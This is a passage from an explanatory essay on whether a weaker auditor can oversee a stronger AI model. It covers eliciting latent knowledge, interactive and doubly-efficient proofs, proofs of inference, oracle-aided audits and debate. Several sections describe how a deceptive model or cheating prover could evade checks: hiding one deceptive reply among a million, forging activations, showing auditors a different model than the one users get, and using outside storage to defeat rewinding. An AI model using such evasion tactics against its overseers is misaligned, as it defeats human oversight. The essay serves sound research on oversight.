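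These examples support the premise that an auditor needs access to what the model knows, but not that the auditor needs the model's capability. In Arbital's version, the overseer is already more capable than the model. An auditor can also have access to what a model knows without fully understanding the model. A computer can fit a straight line to a million data points far faster than a person can, but once the person sees the line's slope and starting value, they probably have access to everything the program knows about the data. Reading the internals can also reduce the auditor's work. A system planning to break into a computer might have a thousand possible attacks, but an auditor who can see which one it is considering only has to think about that one.

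### The diamond and the camera

A weaker auditor still needs a way to extract the knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have inferred that someone would tamper with the camera.

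The vault's owners could train an extra part of the network, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal computation. They would train it on simple scenes where they are sure of the answers. They hope to get a direct translator, which finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into words. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator looks up the points that contain the diamond and reports whether they lie inside the vault. They might instead get a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both reporters give the same answers in every scene that people understand, but when the thief fools the camera, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the owners made mistakes in their training answers, the human simulator scores better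 than the direct translator, because it copies the mistakes.

Favouring the simpler reporter is a natural fix, but it may stop working as the predictor grows. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator only needs a sort of dictionary. Christiano and colleagues point out, however, that the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of human thinking stays the same size. Suppose that simulating a person takes a billion parameters and that translation takes 1% as many parameters as the predictor has. The translator is then simpler until the predictor passes 100 billion parameters, and the human simulator is simpler after that. In this example the fix fails because the capability gap has widened, which is when the owners most need the translator.

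Better training answers help only up to a point. One person could operate the vault and try to fool the others, then supply the true answers. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the camera's software has a hundred flaws a person could think of. The operator considers three of them and exploits one, while an observer considers three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives wrong answers in training, while one that checks all hundred flaws gives right ones. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

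The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, later offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator needs only the video. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers vary a great deal but still don't depend on where the diamond is.

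Christiano and colleagues rejected a method as soon as they could think of one coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely, so their counterexamples are weak evidence about what training usually produces. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that some solution works even in the worst case. Researchers can test whether real reporters translate or simulate by using scenes that fool people but whose true state the experimenters know. Such a test can expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that knows every trick the experimenters know.

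The owners of the vault only need to know whether the diamond is still there. If it isn't, they can reject the plan without learning how the theft works or understanding everything the predictor computes. Christiano and colleagues call this narrow elicitation and think there is a good chance it would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. A weaker auditor might likewise rule out harmful computation without following the rest. In the simplest case, if every path from an input to an output passes through a weight of zero, that input can't affect that output, and the auditor can establish this without knowing what the network is for. Trained networks rarely separate so cleanly, so in practice the auditor has to recognise a harmful computation by what it represents.

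### Concepts that don't match

The concept argument applies here because a translator can exist only if something in the network corresponds to the things people ask about. People think in terms of diamonds and robbers, while a predictor might track only atoms, or use large-scale regularities in society without representing any individual person. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. They worry most about messy mismatches, where the network's internal quantities don't resemble any concept a person would recognise.

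One response is to teach people the missing concepts, using AI assistants to speed up ordinary science. Christiano and colleagues object that training a model might reach the same knowledge with much less computation. In their example, a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might need far more computation to train if it also had to explain why a particular protein folds as it does. People could instead search directly for the picture of the world that gives the best predictions and adopt it. But that picture might not represent the diamond at all, in which case they could predict the video and still not know whether anyone had stolen the diamond.

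The argument conflates the claim that the right translation is hard to find with the claim that none exists. The second claim is hard to believe for ordinary questions. If whether the diamond is in the vault affects what the camera or other sensors will eventually record, a predictor that is right about all of those recordings must somehow represent whether the diamond is there, even if the information is spread over millions of numbers. People's concepts also don't have to match the model's exactly. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who blame flu on miasma, or bad air, questioning an AI that has information about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party because one of them had flu, these people would want the AI to answer that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern they call miasma. If someone poisoned the guests, the AI should answer that it was not.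 The right answers become less clear the further people's concepts are from the truth, and people can't even ask about ideas that only the model has.

The claim that translations are hard to find is more serious, and Christiano and colleagues offer a reply based on checking. Suppose aliens who were simulating our universe gave us the program. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover its rules, but people who could watch the simulation run might work out in a few years which parts of it correspond to everyday objects, and the true correspondence might then seem clearly right. It would be like a certificate, hard to find but easy to recognise. Christiano and colleagues weren't satisfied with this reply, because they wanted to explain how people would recognise the correspondence. A human simulator's answers also seem right to people, so seeming right is not enough.

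Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that AI systems predict DNA and protein sequences using patterns that people often find hard to understand, and that recent papers showed interpretability could help explain them. This is some evidence against the idea that whatever a network learns beyond human knowledge must stay opaque. But a protein model is superhuman in one narrow field, where biologists can test an explanation in the laboratory, and a general reasoning model could be harder to explain. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought it possible that networks would become less comprehensible as they passed human ability. To test this, researchers could take questions with known answers and see whether translations of the models' internals become longer, or less accurate for a given length, as models improve.

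### Predicting a computation and checking its steps

The prediction argument is that anyone who could predict what a stronger model will do could also do it themselves. The time hierarchy theorem appears to support this. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that a computer can answer more questions when it has more time. The modern form of their theorem implies that a program can answer some set of yes-or-no questions in about n³ steps each, where n is the length of the input, but no program can answer all of them in about n² steps each.

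The proof builds a program, D, that contradicts every faster program:

1. D receives the text of some program P as its input.
2. D runs P on P's own text, and stops after about n³ steps.
3. If P has answered by then, D gives the opposite answer. Otherwise D answers "no".

Suppose a faster program F always gave the same answers as D but needed only about n² steps. If D is given the text of F, and that text is long enough, D has time to finish running F despite the extra work of simulating it. Adding comments can make the text as long as needed. D then gives the opposite of F's answer, so the two programs don't always agree after all. If D were the subject model and F an auditor's shortcut for predicting it, the shortcut would have to fail on some input.

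The theorem is about predicting the result of a computation without carrying it out. An auditor with a copy of the model and enough computing power can run it on a given input to see what it does, without being as capable as the model. The theorem also proves only that some computations have no shortcut, and D is designed purely to defeat shortcuts. Many properties of an output do have shortcuts. For example, the last digit of a product can be found without working out the other digits.

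Even when there is no shortcut for the whole computation, each step is easy to check. In a network with 100 layers of 10,000 neurons, where each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, one run takes about 10 billion multiplications. If all the activations are recorded, an auditor can check any single neuron with 10,000 multiplications, a millionth of the total. A million auditors could confirm the entire run by checking one neuron each. One auditor who checked 1,000 neurons at random would have only a 0.1% chance of finding a single false entry in the record.

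Checking steps in this way confirms the arithmetic, which an auditor who can run the model has little reason to doubt, but it doesn't show what the numbers mean. A person could check that neuron 4,012 has the value 0.73 and have no idea that it responds to a customer's name. The time hierarchy theorem is about computing time, not understanding, so it gives little support to the claim that an auditor must be as capable as the model.

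### A fixed threshold or a rising one

The pessimistic view also implies that the capability an auditor needs rises about as fast as the model's. Let r(c) be the minimum capability needed to audit a model of capability c to some fixed standard. If auditors have to match their models, r(c) rises about as fast as c. If there is a threshold, r(c) levels off, and any auditor above that level can audit any model, however large the capability gap. r(c) could also keep rising, but more slowly than c. If it were 40 + c/5 on some scale, an auditor at 60 could audit a model at 100, and an auditor at 80 could audit one at 200.

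People argued over this in 2023, when OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. One commenter took the project to mean that interpreting a model requires a larger one. Another agreed that the interpreter needs some minimum capability but saw no reason for that minimum to rise with the size of the model being interpreted. A bigger network has more neurons to describe, but each might be no harder to describe. If every neuron combined just two neurons from the layer below, writing out a neuron in layer 32 as a function of the original inputs could take more than four billion terms. But someone who already understood layer 31 would only need to work out how the neuron combines two neurons they already understand.

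The first commenter answered that, in their experience of debating, less practised opponents hear "if A then B" as "A and B", taking in the separate claims without seeing how they fit together. A smarter mind might similarly combine its thoughts in more sophisticated ways that a weaker one couldn't follow, even if it could see every piece. The reply was that a patient teacher can break down the combination too. The teacher explains "not A" until it feels like a simple statement, then introduces "or", and can then restate "if A then B" as "not A, or B".

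The layer-by-layer argument works only if each layer has a manageable description in terms of the one below. This isn't guaranteed, because neurons in real networks take input from thousands of others, and many respond to several unrelated things. Even understanding the parts may not be enough, as with the network that Katz and colleagues built from a 3-SAT puzzle. Matching that network's capability wouldn't help much either, because it only computes one output for each input and doesn't store the puzzle's solution anywhere.

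Researchers could test whether there is a threshold by keeping one auditor fixed, planting comparable flaws in a series of increasingly capable subject models, and recording how often the auditor finds and correctly explains them. A success rate that levels off well above chance would suggest a threshold, while one that keeps falling as the capability gap widens would suggest that auditors must become more capable as their subjects do. The subject models should be the same size where possible, since otherwise the success rate might fall only because there was more to read. Existing comparisons of explanation scores across model sizes have this problem. A model auditing itself may also have privileged access to its own computation, so comparing it with an equally capable outside auditor would show whether capability alone explains its success.

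### Tools and many copies

An auditor can have help, including from automated tools. Reluplex proved absence claims about a collision-avoidance system with no information about aviation beyond the properties people gave it. Tools like this lower r(c) for a particular task, provided someone can state the task exactly.

AI auditors can also work in large numbers. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought it reasonably likely that AI systems would do the equivalent of thousands of years of expert interpretability research before anyone built superintelligence. He said he couldn't reason well about what would follow. The AI systems might, for example, inspect every feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activations into a long list of simpler components. If there were ten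 million features and each took a minute, a thousand copies of an auditor would need about a week. Nanda still expected other ways of overseeing AI to be a better use of their time.

Extra copies of the auditor clearly help when there is too much for one to read. They help less when the auditor lacks a concept, because copies of one model tend to share its blind spots. They could still run experiments, build on each other's results and perhaps arrive at the concept, as scientists do. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally beyond human understanding. If large enough teams can, each member may need no more than human ability. He defines a standard that requires a question-answering system to be better informed than any particular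 computation simpler than itself. A team that met this standard could consist entirely of weak members, but it might need more total computation than the model it audits. Researchers could measure how much a team gains by doubling its size at several capability gaps. If the gains shrink towards zero as the gap widens, the team probably lacks something that extra members don't supply.

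## Can a weak auditor check a proof given by a stronger model?

A stronger model could do the hard part of an audit and then try to prove its answer to a weaker auditor who doesn't trust it. Computer scientists have studied this arrangement, called an interactive proof, since the 1980s. A powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weaker verifier, which tests the prover's argument and then accepts or rejects its claim.

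A proof system must be complete and sound. It is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim, and sound if the verifier almost always rejects a false claim, whatever the prover does. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which the verifier must run in polynomial time but a cheating prover may have unlimited computing power. Soundness in this sense therefore holds however much more capable the prover is than the verifier.

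The factors of RSA-896 are the simplest kind of proof, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier asks nothing. A verifier that can interact with the prover can check much more, because it can ask random questions that the prover couldn't have prepared for.

### One bad input out of eight

Suppose a network has three binary inputs and misbehaves when

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ · x₂ · (1 − x₃)

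equals 1. The only bad input is (1, 1, 0), but the prover claims that there are none. This amounts to claiming that g adds up to 0 over all eight inputs, when the true total is 1. The auditor could simply try all eight, but the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund and three colleagues published in 1992, also works when there are far too many inputs to try.

The protocol relies on the fact that the formula for g still gives an answer when the inputs are numbers other than 0 and 1. Here the arithmetic is modulo 97, which means that only remainders after division by 97 count and every number lies between 0 and 96. The protocol then goes as follows:

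1. With x₁ left open, the sum of g over the four settings of x₂ and x₃ is simply x₁. An honest prover would send this formula. The verifier puts in 0 and then 1 and adds the results, which gives 0 + 1 = 1. That contradicts the claimed total of 0, so a cheating prover has to send a different straight-line formula, such as 1 − 2x₁ or just 0.
2. The verifier picks a random number r₁ from 0 to 96 and puts it into the prover's formula. The result becomes the prover's new claim, which is about the sum of g(r₁, x₂, x₃) over the four settings of x₂ and x₃. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula gives the true value for at most one of the 97 possible choices. Otherwise, the prover now has another false claim to defend.
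3. They do the same with x₂ and a random number r₂, and then with x₃ and a random number r₃.
4. Only a claim about the single value g(r₁, r₂, r₃) is left. The verifier computes this value from the formula for g and accepts if it matches.

Suppose the prover sends the formula 0 every time and the verifier draws 20, 30 and 50. The verifier computes 20 × 30 × (1 − 50), which is 88 modulo 97. The prover claimed 0, so the verifier rejects.

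To escape, the prover needs a lucky draw in at least one of the three rounds, which has a chance of at most 3/97, or about 3%. The prover who always sends 0 comes close to this limit, escaping only if r₁ = 0, r₂ = 0 or r₃ = 1. If the verifier runs the protocol four times with fresh random numbers, the chance of escaping every time is below one in a million.

The protocol works because one bad input makes the formula non-zero at most points in a much larger table. Only one of the eight binary inputs makes g non-zero, but about 97% of the combinations of three numbers from 0 to 96 do (884,736 of 912,673). *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) states the general principle that a non-zero polynomial of low degree rarely equals zero at a random point.

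The verifier doesn't need the prover in this toy case. Since g never multiplies an input by itself, a non-zero value anywhere proves that some binary input is bad. Most formulas lack this property. For example, x₁(1 − x₁) is 0 at both binary values of x₁ and non-zero everywhere else, so a non-zero value at a random point wouldn't show that a binary input is bad. For formulas like this, the verifier has to know the sum over only the binary inputs, and needs the prover's help to check it.

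The prover must also not learn r₁ until it has sent the first formula, because otherwise it could choose a false line that crosses the true one at r₁. The two parties could have agreed on the random numbers beforehand, so a recording of their conversation doesn't convince anyone who wasn't present, whereas anyone who sees the factors of a number can check them by multiplying.

### The search that the prover has to do

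When its weights are visible, a network can be read as a circuit, which is a fixed series of simple operations, and a circuit can be turned into a formula like g. In the formula, "a and b" becomes a · b, "not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Adding a variable for each intermediate result keeps the formula short. The classical theorems therefore apply to any exact question about what the network computes, such as whether some permitted input raises a certain output above 0.9. Even if the answer is no and no short certificate is known, a weak verifier can check the answer by exchanging messages with a prover.

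Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ, and polynomial memory is also enough for the counting problems in #P. So an interactive proof exists for every question that Barceló and colleagues asked about neural networks, including whether a decision has a short sufficient reason.

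The drawback is that the honest prover generally has to add up g over every combination of inputs to send the first formula in the sum-check protocol. This takes as much work as trying every combination, and each extra binary input doubles it. Interaction shifts this work to the prover without reducing it, so the verifier's work grows only with the number of inputs and the length of the formula.

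A stronger model has a larger budget than its auditor, but the budget is still limited. If a safe network is too big for anybody to search, even an honest model can't prove the network safe in this way, and the auditor can't tell whether the model failed for that reason or because it is hiding something.

### Proving that a computation gave a result

In a doubly-efficient proof, the honest prover runs in polynomial time, and the verifier takes less time, roughly proportional to the length of the input. Soundness can still hold against cheating provers with unlimited computing power. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published the best-known example in 2008. Their protocol splits a computation into layers. A round of sum-check reduces the prover's claim about the output to a claim about one random combination of the values in the layer before. The two parties repeat this layer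 by layer until they reach the input, which the verifier can read. For a computation of S steps in D layers on n inputs, the verifier's time is about n + D, multiplied by factors that grow only with the logarithm of S.

Spot checks will probably miss a single false activation. Random combinations fix this weakness because each one depends on all the neurons, so one false value almost always changes it.

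The same idea works for a single layer, in a check that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s. Suppose 10,000 inputs pass through a layer of 10,000 neurons, each with 10,000 incoming weights. Computing the results takes a trillion multiplications. To check them, the verifier adds the 10,000 inputs together in random proportions and runs only the sum through the weights. The output should equal the claimed results added in the same proportions. This takes about 300 million multiplications, and if the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime, false results almost never pass. The check saves work because the layer uses the same weights for every input. With a single input, just reading the weights would take about as long as running the layer.

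These protocols use exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers. If the verifier tolerates small discrepancies, a cheating prover can introduce a small error at every step, and these errors could add up to a badly wrong output. Most existing systems avoid this by proving that a particular rounded version of the computation was correct. Das and colleagues instead adapt the layered protocol so that the prover and the verifier can both round. They work out the tolerances backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output leaves a detectable error at every later step of the check. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose output is very close to the exact one, and almost always rejects an output that is more than a chosen distance from it.

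The proof shows the verifier that a stated computation, on a stated input, gave a stated result. For the coding assistant with a customer's name as its trigger, a perfect proof would show only that this assistant wrote this code, without revealing its flaw. Such a proof is still useful to an auditor because it can show that a developer is running the same model the auditor inspected. Without this check, a developer could show auditors an unbiased model and serve users a biased one.

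*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that full cryptographic proofs of this kind typically multiply the prover's work by 1,000 or more. One system takes about 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. The paper's own method takes milliseconds. The server first sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of all the activations, which it can't change afterwards. The client picks a random output neuron, then a random neuron that feeds into it, and so on back to the input. For each neuron on this path, the server reveals the activations that feed into it, and the client uses them and the true weights to recompute the neuron's value.

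Anchuri and colleagues first tried checking single neurons at random, which worked badly because the discrepancies they saw were mostly in the late layers. In their experiments on an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, checking whole paths detected every substitution of a very different model. It also withstood several deliberate attempts to forge activations. But the evidence for soundness is partly experimental. If a server falsified one neuron in a layer of 10,000 and computed everything after it correctly, each path would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching it. The method suits a client who makes many queries or can penalise a server for cheating better than it suits an auditor worried about one carefully placed change.

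The stated computation could also be an audit. A developer might run a verification program such as Reluplex on its network for a day, then use cryptographic tools to prove to an outside auditor that the program ran correctly and found no violation. The auditor could check the proof much faster than they could repeat the search. But if producing the proof took 1,000 times as much work as the run itself, it would take nearly three years on the same machines.

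A model may also need training to act as a prover. Noga Amit, Goldwasser and two colleagues introduced self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove to the verifier that it is correct. Chen and colleagues explain that soundness has its usual meaning here, but completeness holds only on average over some distribution of questions. The verifier will almost never accept a wrong answer, but it may reject a right one if the model proves it badly. Amit and colleagues trained models for computations that already have interactive proofs, so the auditor still has to state what the model should prove.

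### Questions that only people can answer

An auditor usually wants to know whether a model is deceptive or safe to deploy. Nobody has a formula for either, so people have to judge. Complexity theorists would treat these people as an oracle, a source that answers queries without revealing how it reached its answers.

Suppose an audit runs a model on a million prompts, asks a person whether each reply is deceptive, and passes the model if the answer is always no. A doubly-efficient proof can cover the replies, because the weights determine them, but it can't cover the person's answers. In the toy example, the verifier finished by computing g at (20, 30, 50). A person can judge the reply to a real prompt, but no prompt has 20 as its first bit, so the verifier can't take that last step here.

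A proof system relativizes if its guarantees still hold when both parties can consult any oracle. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize, because when the oracle gives random answers, some problems that a computer with limited memory can solve by consulting it have no interactive proof. Chen and colleagues cite the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which considers relativization necessary for such results to matter to AI safety. Debate between two competing provers does relativize, but the verifier has to assume one of them is truthful.

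Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved a limit for a single prover in a setting with a random oracle, which gives a random answer to each new question and the same answer if the question is repeated. For any running time t, some computation takes t steps but has no proof that a verifier can check with far fewer than t queries to the oracle. The limit still holds if the prover and verifier exchange more messages, or if soundness is required only against provers with limited resources.

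Suppose exactly one reply in the audit of a million is deceptive. A cheating prover lies about that reply, reports every other answer truthfully, and carries out the rest of the audit correctly. The verifier can discover the lie only by asking a person about that reply, and checking 1,000 answers at random gives a 0.1% chance of doing so. The random combinations that exposed a false activation don't help, because the verifier can't independently compute what the combination of human answers should be.

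### Audits that tolerate some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid this limit by restricting the computations or the oracles. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A prover has to falsify more than 1% of the answers to change the result of a 1%-robust audit, and random checks can detect falsification at that rate.

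In their simplest protocol, the audit fixes all its questions in advance. It has three steps:

1. The prover carries out the audit and records every question and answer. It then starts an interactive proof that the record leads to the claimed result. The verifier needs only a few entries of the record to complete this proof.
2. The prover reveals those entries, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle to confirm the answers.
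3. The prover shows, with a doubly-efficient proof, that these are the questions the audit should have asked.

Checking a proof gets harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, as when an auditor reads one group of neurons and then decides which to read next. A single false answer could change many later questions, and the prover could choose among several false records as it went along. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover send checksums of the record at the start. The prover can instead send a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole record, which reduces the number of queries but makes soundness depend on cryptography.

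| What the audit or oracle is like | Which provers soundness covers | Verifier's queries to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, all questions fixed in advance | any prover | about σ/ε |
| ε-robust, d stages of questions that depend on earlier answers | any prover | about σd/ε |
| ε-robust, with a cryptographic fingerprint | provers with limited computing power | about 1/ε |
| Low-degree oracle, audit need not be robust | provers with limited computing power | 1 |

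In the first two rows, the chance that a false claim passes is at most 1 in 2^σ. The second row leaves out some logarithmic factors. With the fingerprint, the verifier checks 2/ε random entries. For ε = 1% that is 200 queries, whether the audit has ten thousand questions or ten million. If more than 1% of the answers are false, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is below 14%, and repeating the protocol reduces it further.

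A low-degree oracle answers queries using a low-degree polynomial. The verifier needs to query it only once, at a random point, because two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small fraction of points. But the oracle has to answer at points such as (20, 30, 50). Any database can be extended to do this, whereas people can't answer such queries, for the same reason that sum-check failed with them. A developer could train a classifier to imitate people's judgments and use its weights as an explicit circuit, but the proof would then certify the classifier's verdicts, including its mistakes.

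Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the answers come from people, because people make mistakes and an audit whose result depended on every answer being right wouldn't mean much. They suggest that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

This works for some audits and not for others. Suppose an audit fails any model that gives deceptive replies to more than 1% of a million prompts, and this model does so on 3%. A prover has to falsify about 20,000 answers to get it through, and 100 random checks would probably find one of them. (For a simple count, the auditor could also estimate the rate from a random sample and do without the prover. The protocols are more useful when later questions depend on earlier answers.)

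An audit that fails a model for a single deceptive reply is much less robust, and redundancy barely helps. With five judges for each reply, the prover can hide the one bad reply by changing three of the five million answers. The audit therefore tolerates only two wrong answers, so 1/ε is 2.5 million, more than the number of replies. An absence claim based on human judgment is close to the worst case for these protocols. An existence claim needs no protocol, because the prover can show the verifier the deceptive reply and the verifier can ask a person about it.

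### Rewinding the prover and signing the answers

An auditor who controls the machine running an AI prover can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the state and ask another, which is impossible with a human witness. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai et al., 2026) builds a protocol on this ability. The restored state contains no trace of the auditor's earlier questions, so the model can't fit one answer to another and has to behave as if it had written down the entire record in advance. For robust computations, the auditor needs about 1/ε queries, as with a cryptographic fingerprint, but the protocol is also sound against provers with unlimited computing power.

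That matters more when the prover may be better at breaking cryptography than the people relying on it. Guan and colleagues doubt that oversight of AI should depend on such assumptions. They note that the AI models' results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, if correct, also give a subexponential algorithm for the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography. Those results were still under review when they wrote.

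They also ran the protocol, using as the oracle a weak image classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation queried the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from the same image and took a majority vote. At every size they tried, up to about 67 million queries in the full computation, the verifier made a median of 74 to 80 queries and had less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false result. For the larger computations, the prover took about 60 times as long as the computation alone.

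Guan and colleagues chose images on which the vote was fairly lopsided, so reversing it would typically require changing about 31% of the answers. With ε = 1%, sampling to the same level of confidence would take about 2,800 queries. The experiment also tests a much simpler computation than an audit of a network's internals. Soundness fails if the prover has any storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. For example, a model that could write to an outside file could use it to keep track of which questions the verifier had already asked.

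Digital signatures remove the need for robustness. The people or services that act as the oracle sign each question together with its answer. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) showed in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that a prover can then prove the result of any computation that uses the oracle. Changing even one answer would require forging a signature, so the verifier would catch the prover who hid one deceptive reply out of a million. The verifier has to trust whoever signs the answers, and soundness again depends on cryptography.

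Signatures don't save any human work, though, because a person has to judge and sign all million replies. In the other protocols, a strong model could predict what people would say, and the verifier would consult real people only for the spot checks. Signatures help later, when others want to check the result. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, show that signed answers allow a short proof that any number of auditors can check without asking the oracle anything. The prover can also update the proof as an AI system continues working, without storing the full history.

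Without signatures, Goldwasser and Kalai's short proofs work only for robust computations, and the verifier must keep a secret key that hides which answers it will check. They proved that, in general, a public check can't replace this secret one if it uses no randomness, makes few queries and relies on only a short set of public parameters. An outside auditor could check a proof with its secret key, but couldn't simply publish the proof for others to check.

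Chiesa and colleagues were mainly interested in secrecy, which would matter to rival states or developers who want to verify compliance without revealing their models. For ordinary computations, a prover can often convince a verifier without revealing anything else. They proved that this kind of secrecy is impossible in general when the computation consults an oracle, even if the verifier may do as much work as the computation requires. In their example, a company claims that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. A verifier can't ask the laboratory about the molecule without knowing what it is. Signed results solve this problem too, because the verifier no longer has to ask the laboratory.

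All these protocols also assume that the verifier can describe the computation, even if it can't carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when the verifier can't describe it. An auditor who asks "is anything wrong with this model?" has this problem. The weights describe what the model does, but nobody has written down a procedure that finds everything wrong with it. If the auditor picks a procedure that tests for the wrong things, a sound proof will still confirm that the model passed it.

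### A verifier that makes mistakes

Theorems about interactive proofs usually assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly. People don't, and neither do AI models. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out what happens when a person checks an AI model's claims and sometimes gets a check wrong. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the verifier does it correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the verifier bungles, so the chance of passing rises from q to

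1 − c(1 − q).

For the toy network, q is 3/97. If the verifier runs the protocol correctly 90% of the time, the limit on a false claim's chance of passing rises from about 3% to about 13%. Repeating the protocol can make up for this. A perfect verifier needs four runs to bring the chance below one in a million, and one that is right 90% of the time needs seven.

Repetition also makes it harder to prove a true claim. Zhang and colleagues' verifier rejects as soon as any check fails, and a mistake can make an honest prover fail. If every mistake did so, a true claim would pass all seven runs only about 48% of the time. So a verifier with limited reliability can't keep adding runs to gain confidence without eventually rejecting most true claims. Splitting a hard check into several easier ones may help, if people make far fewer mistakes on the easier ones. In an example from Zhang and colleagues,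 five small random checks of a matrix multiplication meet both error targets, while doing the whole multiplication with the same total effort doesn't. They assumed the difficulty of each task and didn't measure it.

The paper also includes simulations in which one language model, the verifier, questioned another, the prover, about difficult exam questions. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. When the prover was told to defend a wrong answer, the verifier usually rejected the answer. No people took part, so the results are weak evidence about c for a human auditor.

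The formula also requires c to hold whatever the prover says and whatever happened in earlier rounds. For arithmetic, a simple program can keep c close to 1 against any prover. A person judging whether a reply is deceptive is easier to fool, because a capable model may be able to choose replies that people misjudge. If it finds a reply that a judge always misjudges, c is 0 for that reply, and asking the same judge again adds no evidence.

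## What changes when two strong models argue before a weak auditor?

A judge who keeps misjudging the same deceptive reply needs someone to point out the deception, and the model that wrote the reply has no incentive to do so. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving this job to a second model of equal strength. The two models play a zero-sum game in which they answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model said the most useful true things.

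Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem or its solution. The debate also stays short because each statement attacks one weak point, so the judge doesn't have to read every possible argument about every destination. Their central claim is that lying in this kind of debate is harder than refuting a lie, but they say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

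If both sides play perfectly, a short debate can settle questions that have no known short certificate. For example, suppose the question is whether a network's decision has a sufficient reason with at most k features. Alice names the features. If they aren't sufficient, Bob names a setting of the other features that reverses the decision, and the auditor runs the network on it once. These two moves settle a question that is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Irving and colleagues showed that with more moves, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge doesn't have to read the whole debate, and the number of places it must look at grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. But perfect play can take a lot of computation, since Bob may have to search through every setting of the remaining features.

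### Asking a person about one reply

A single prover can also prove anything in PSPACE, so a second prover matters most when human judgment is part of the computation. In the audit of a million replies, a lone prover could hide the one deceptive reply. A second model that can predict people's judgments would point out that reply, and the auditor would ask a person just one question about it, without needing a formula for how people judge.

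Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved a general result of this kind for debaters with limited computing power. One debater writes out the whole computation, including the answer a person would give wherever the computation needs one. The other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater does little more work than the computation requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions people must answer doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

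That result assumes that a question always gets the same answer, but people disagree. In a second version, the first debater states probabilities, such as that three quarters of people would find a serious flaw in a study of caffeine and learning. If the other debater objects, the judge polls people about that study. The size of the poll grows with K², where K measures how much the final result can change when all the probabilities change slightly.

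For the audit of a million replies, K is about a million. Suppose each reply has a one in a million chance of a person calling it deceptive, and a debater reports zero for all of them. No poll of practical size would show that any single figure is wrong, but together the errors would lower the reported chance that the model fails the audit from 63% to zero. The number of answers needed grows with K², which is a trillion here, so asking people about every reply would take fewer answers. A second prover therefore removes the need for a robust audit when people's answers are fixed, but not when they vary. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires millions of answers about the disputed step.

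Doubly-efficient debate also requires an argument that a person with unlimited patience could check in full. Nobody has such an argument for what a large network is doing, although a complete record of its arithmetic is easy to produce.

### Forty halvings of a forward pass

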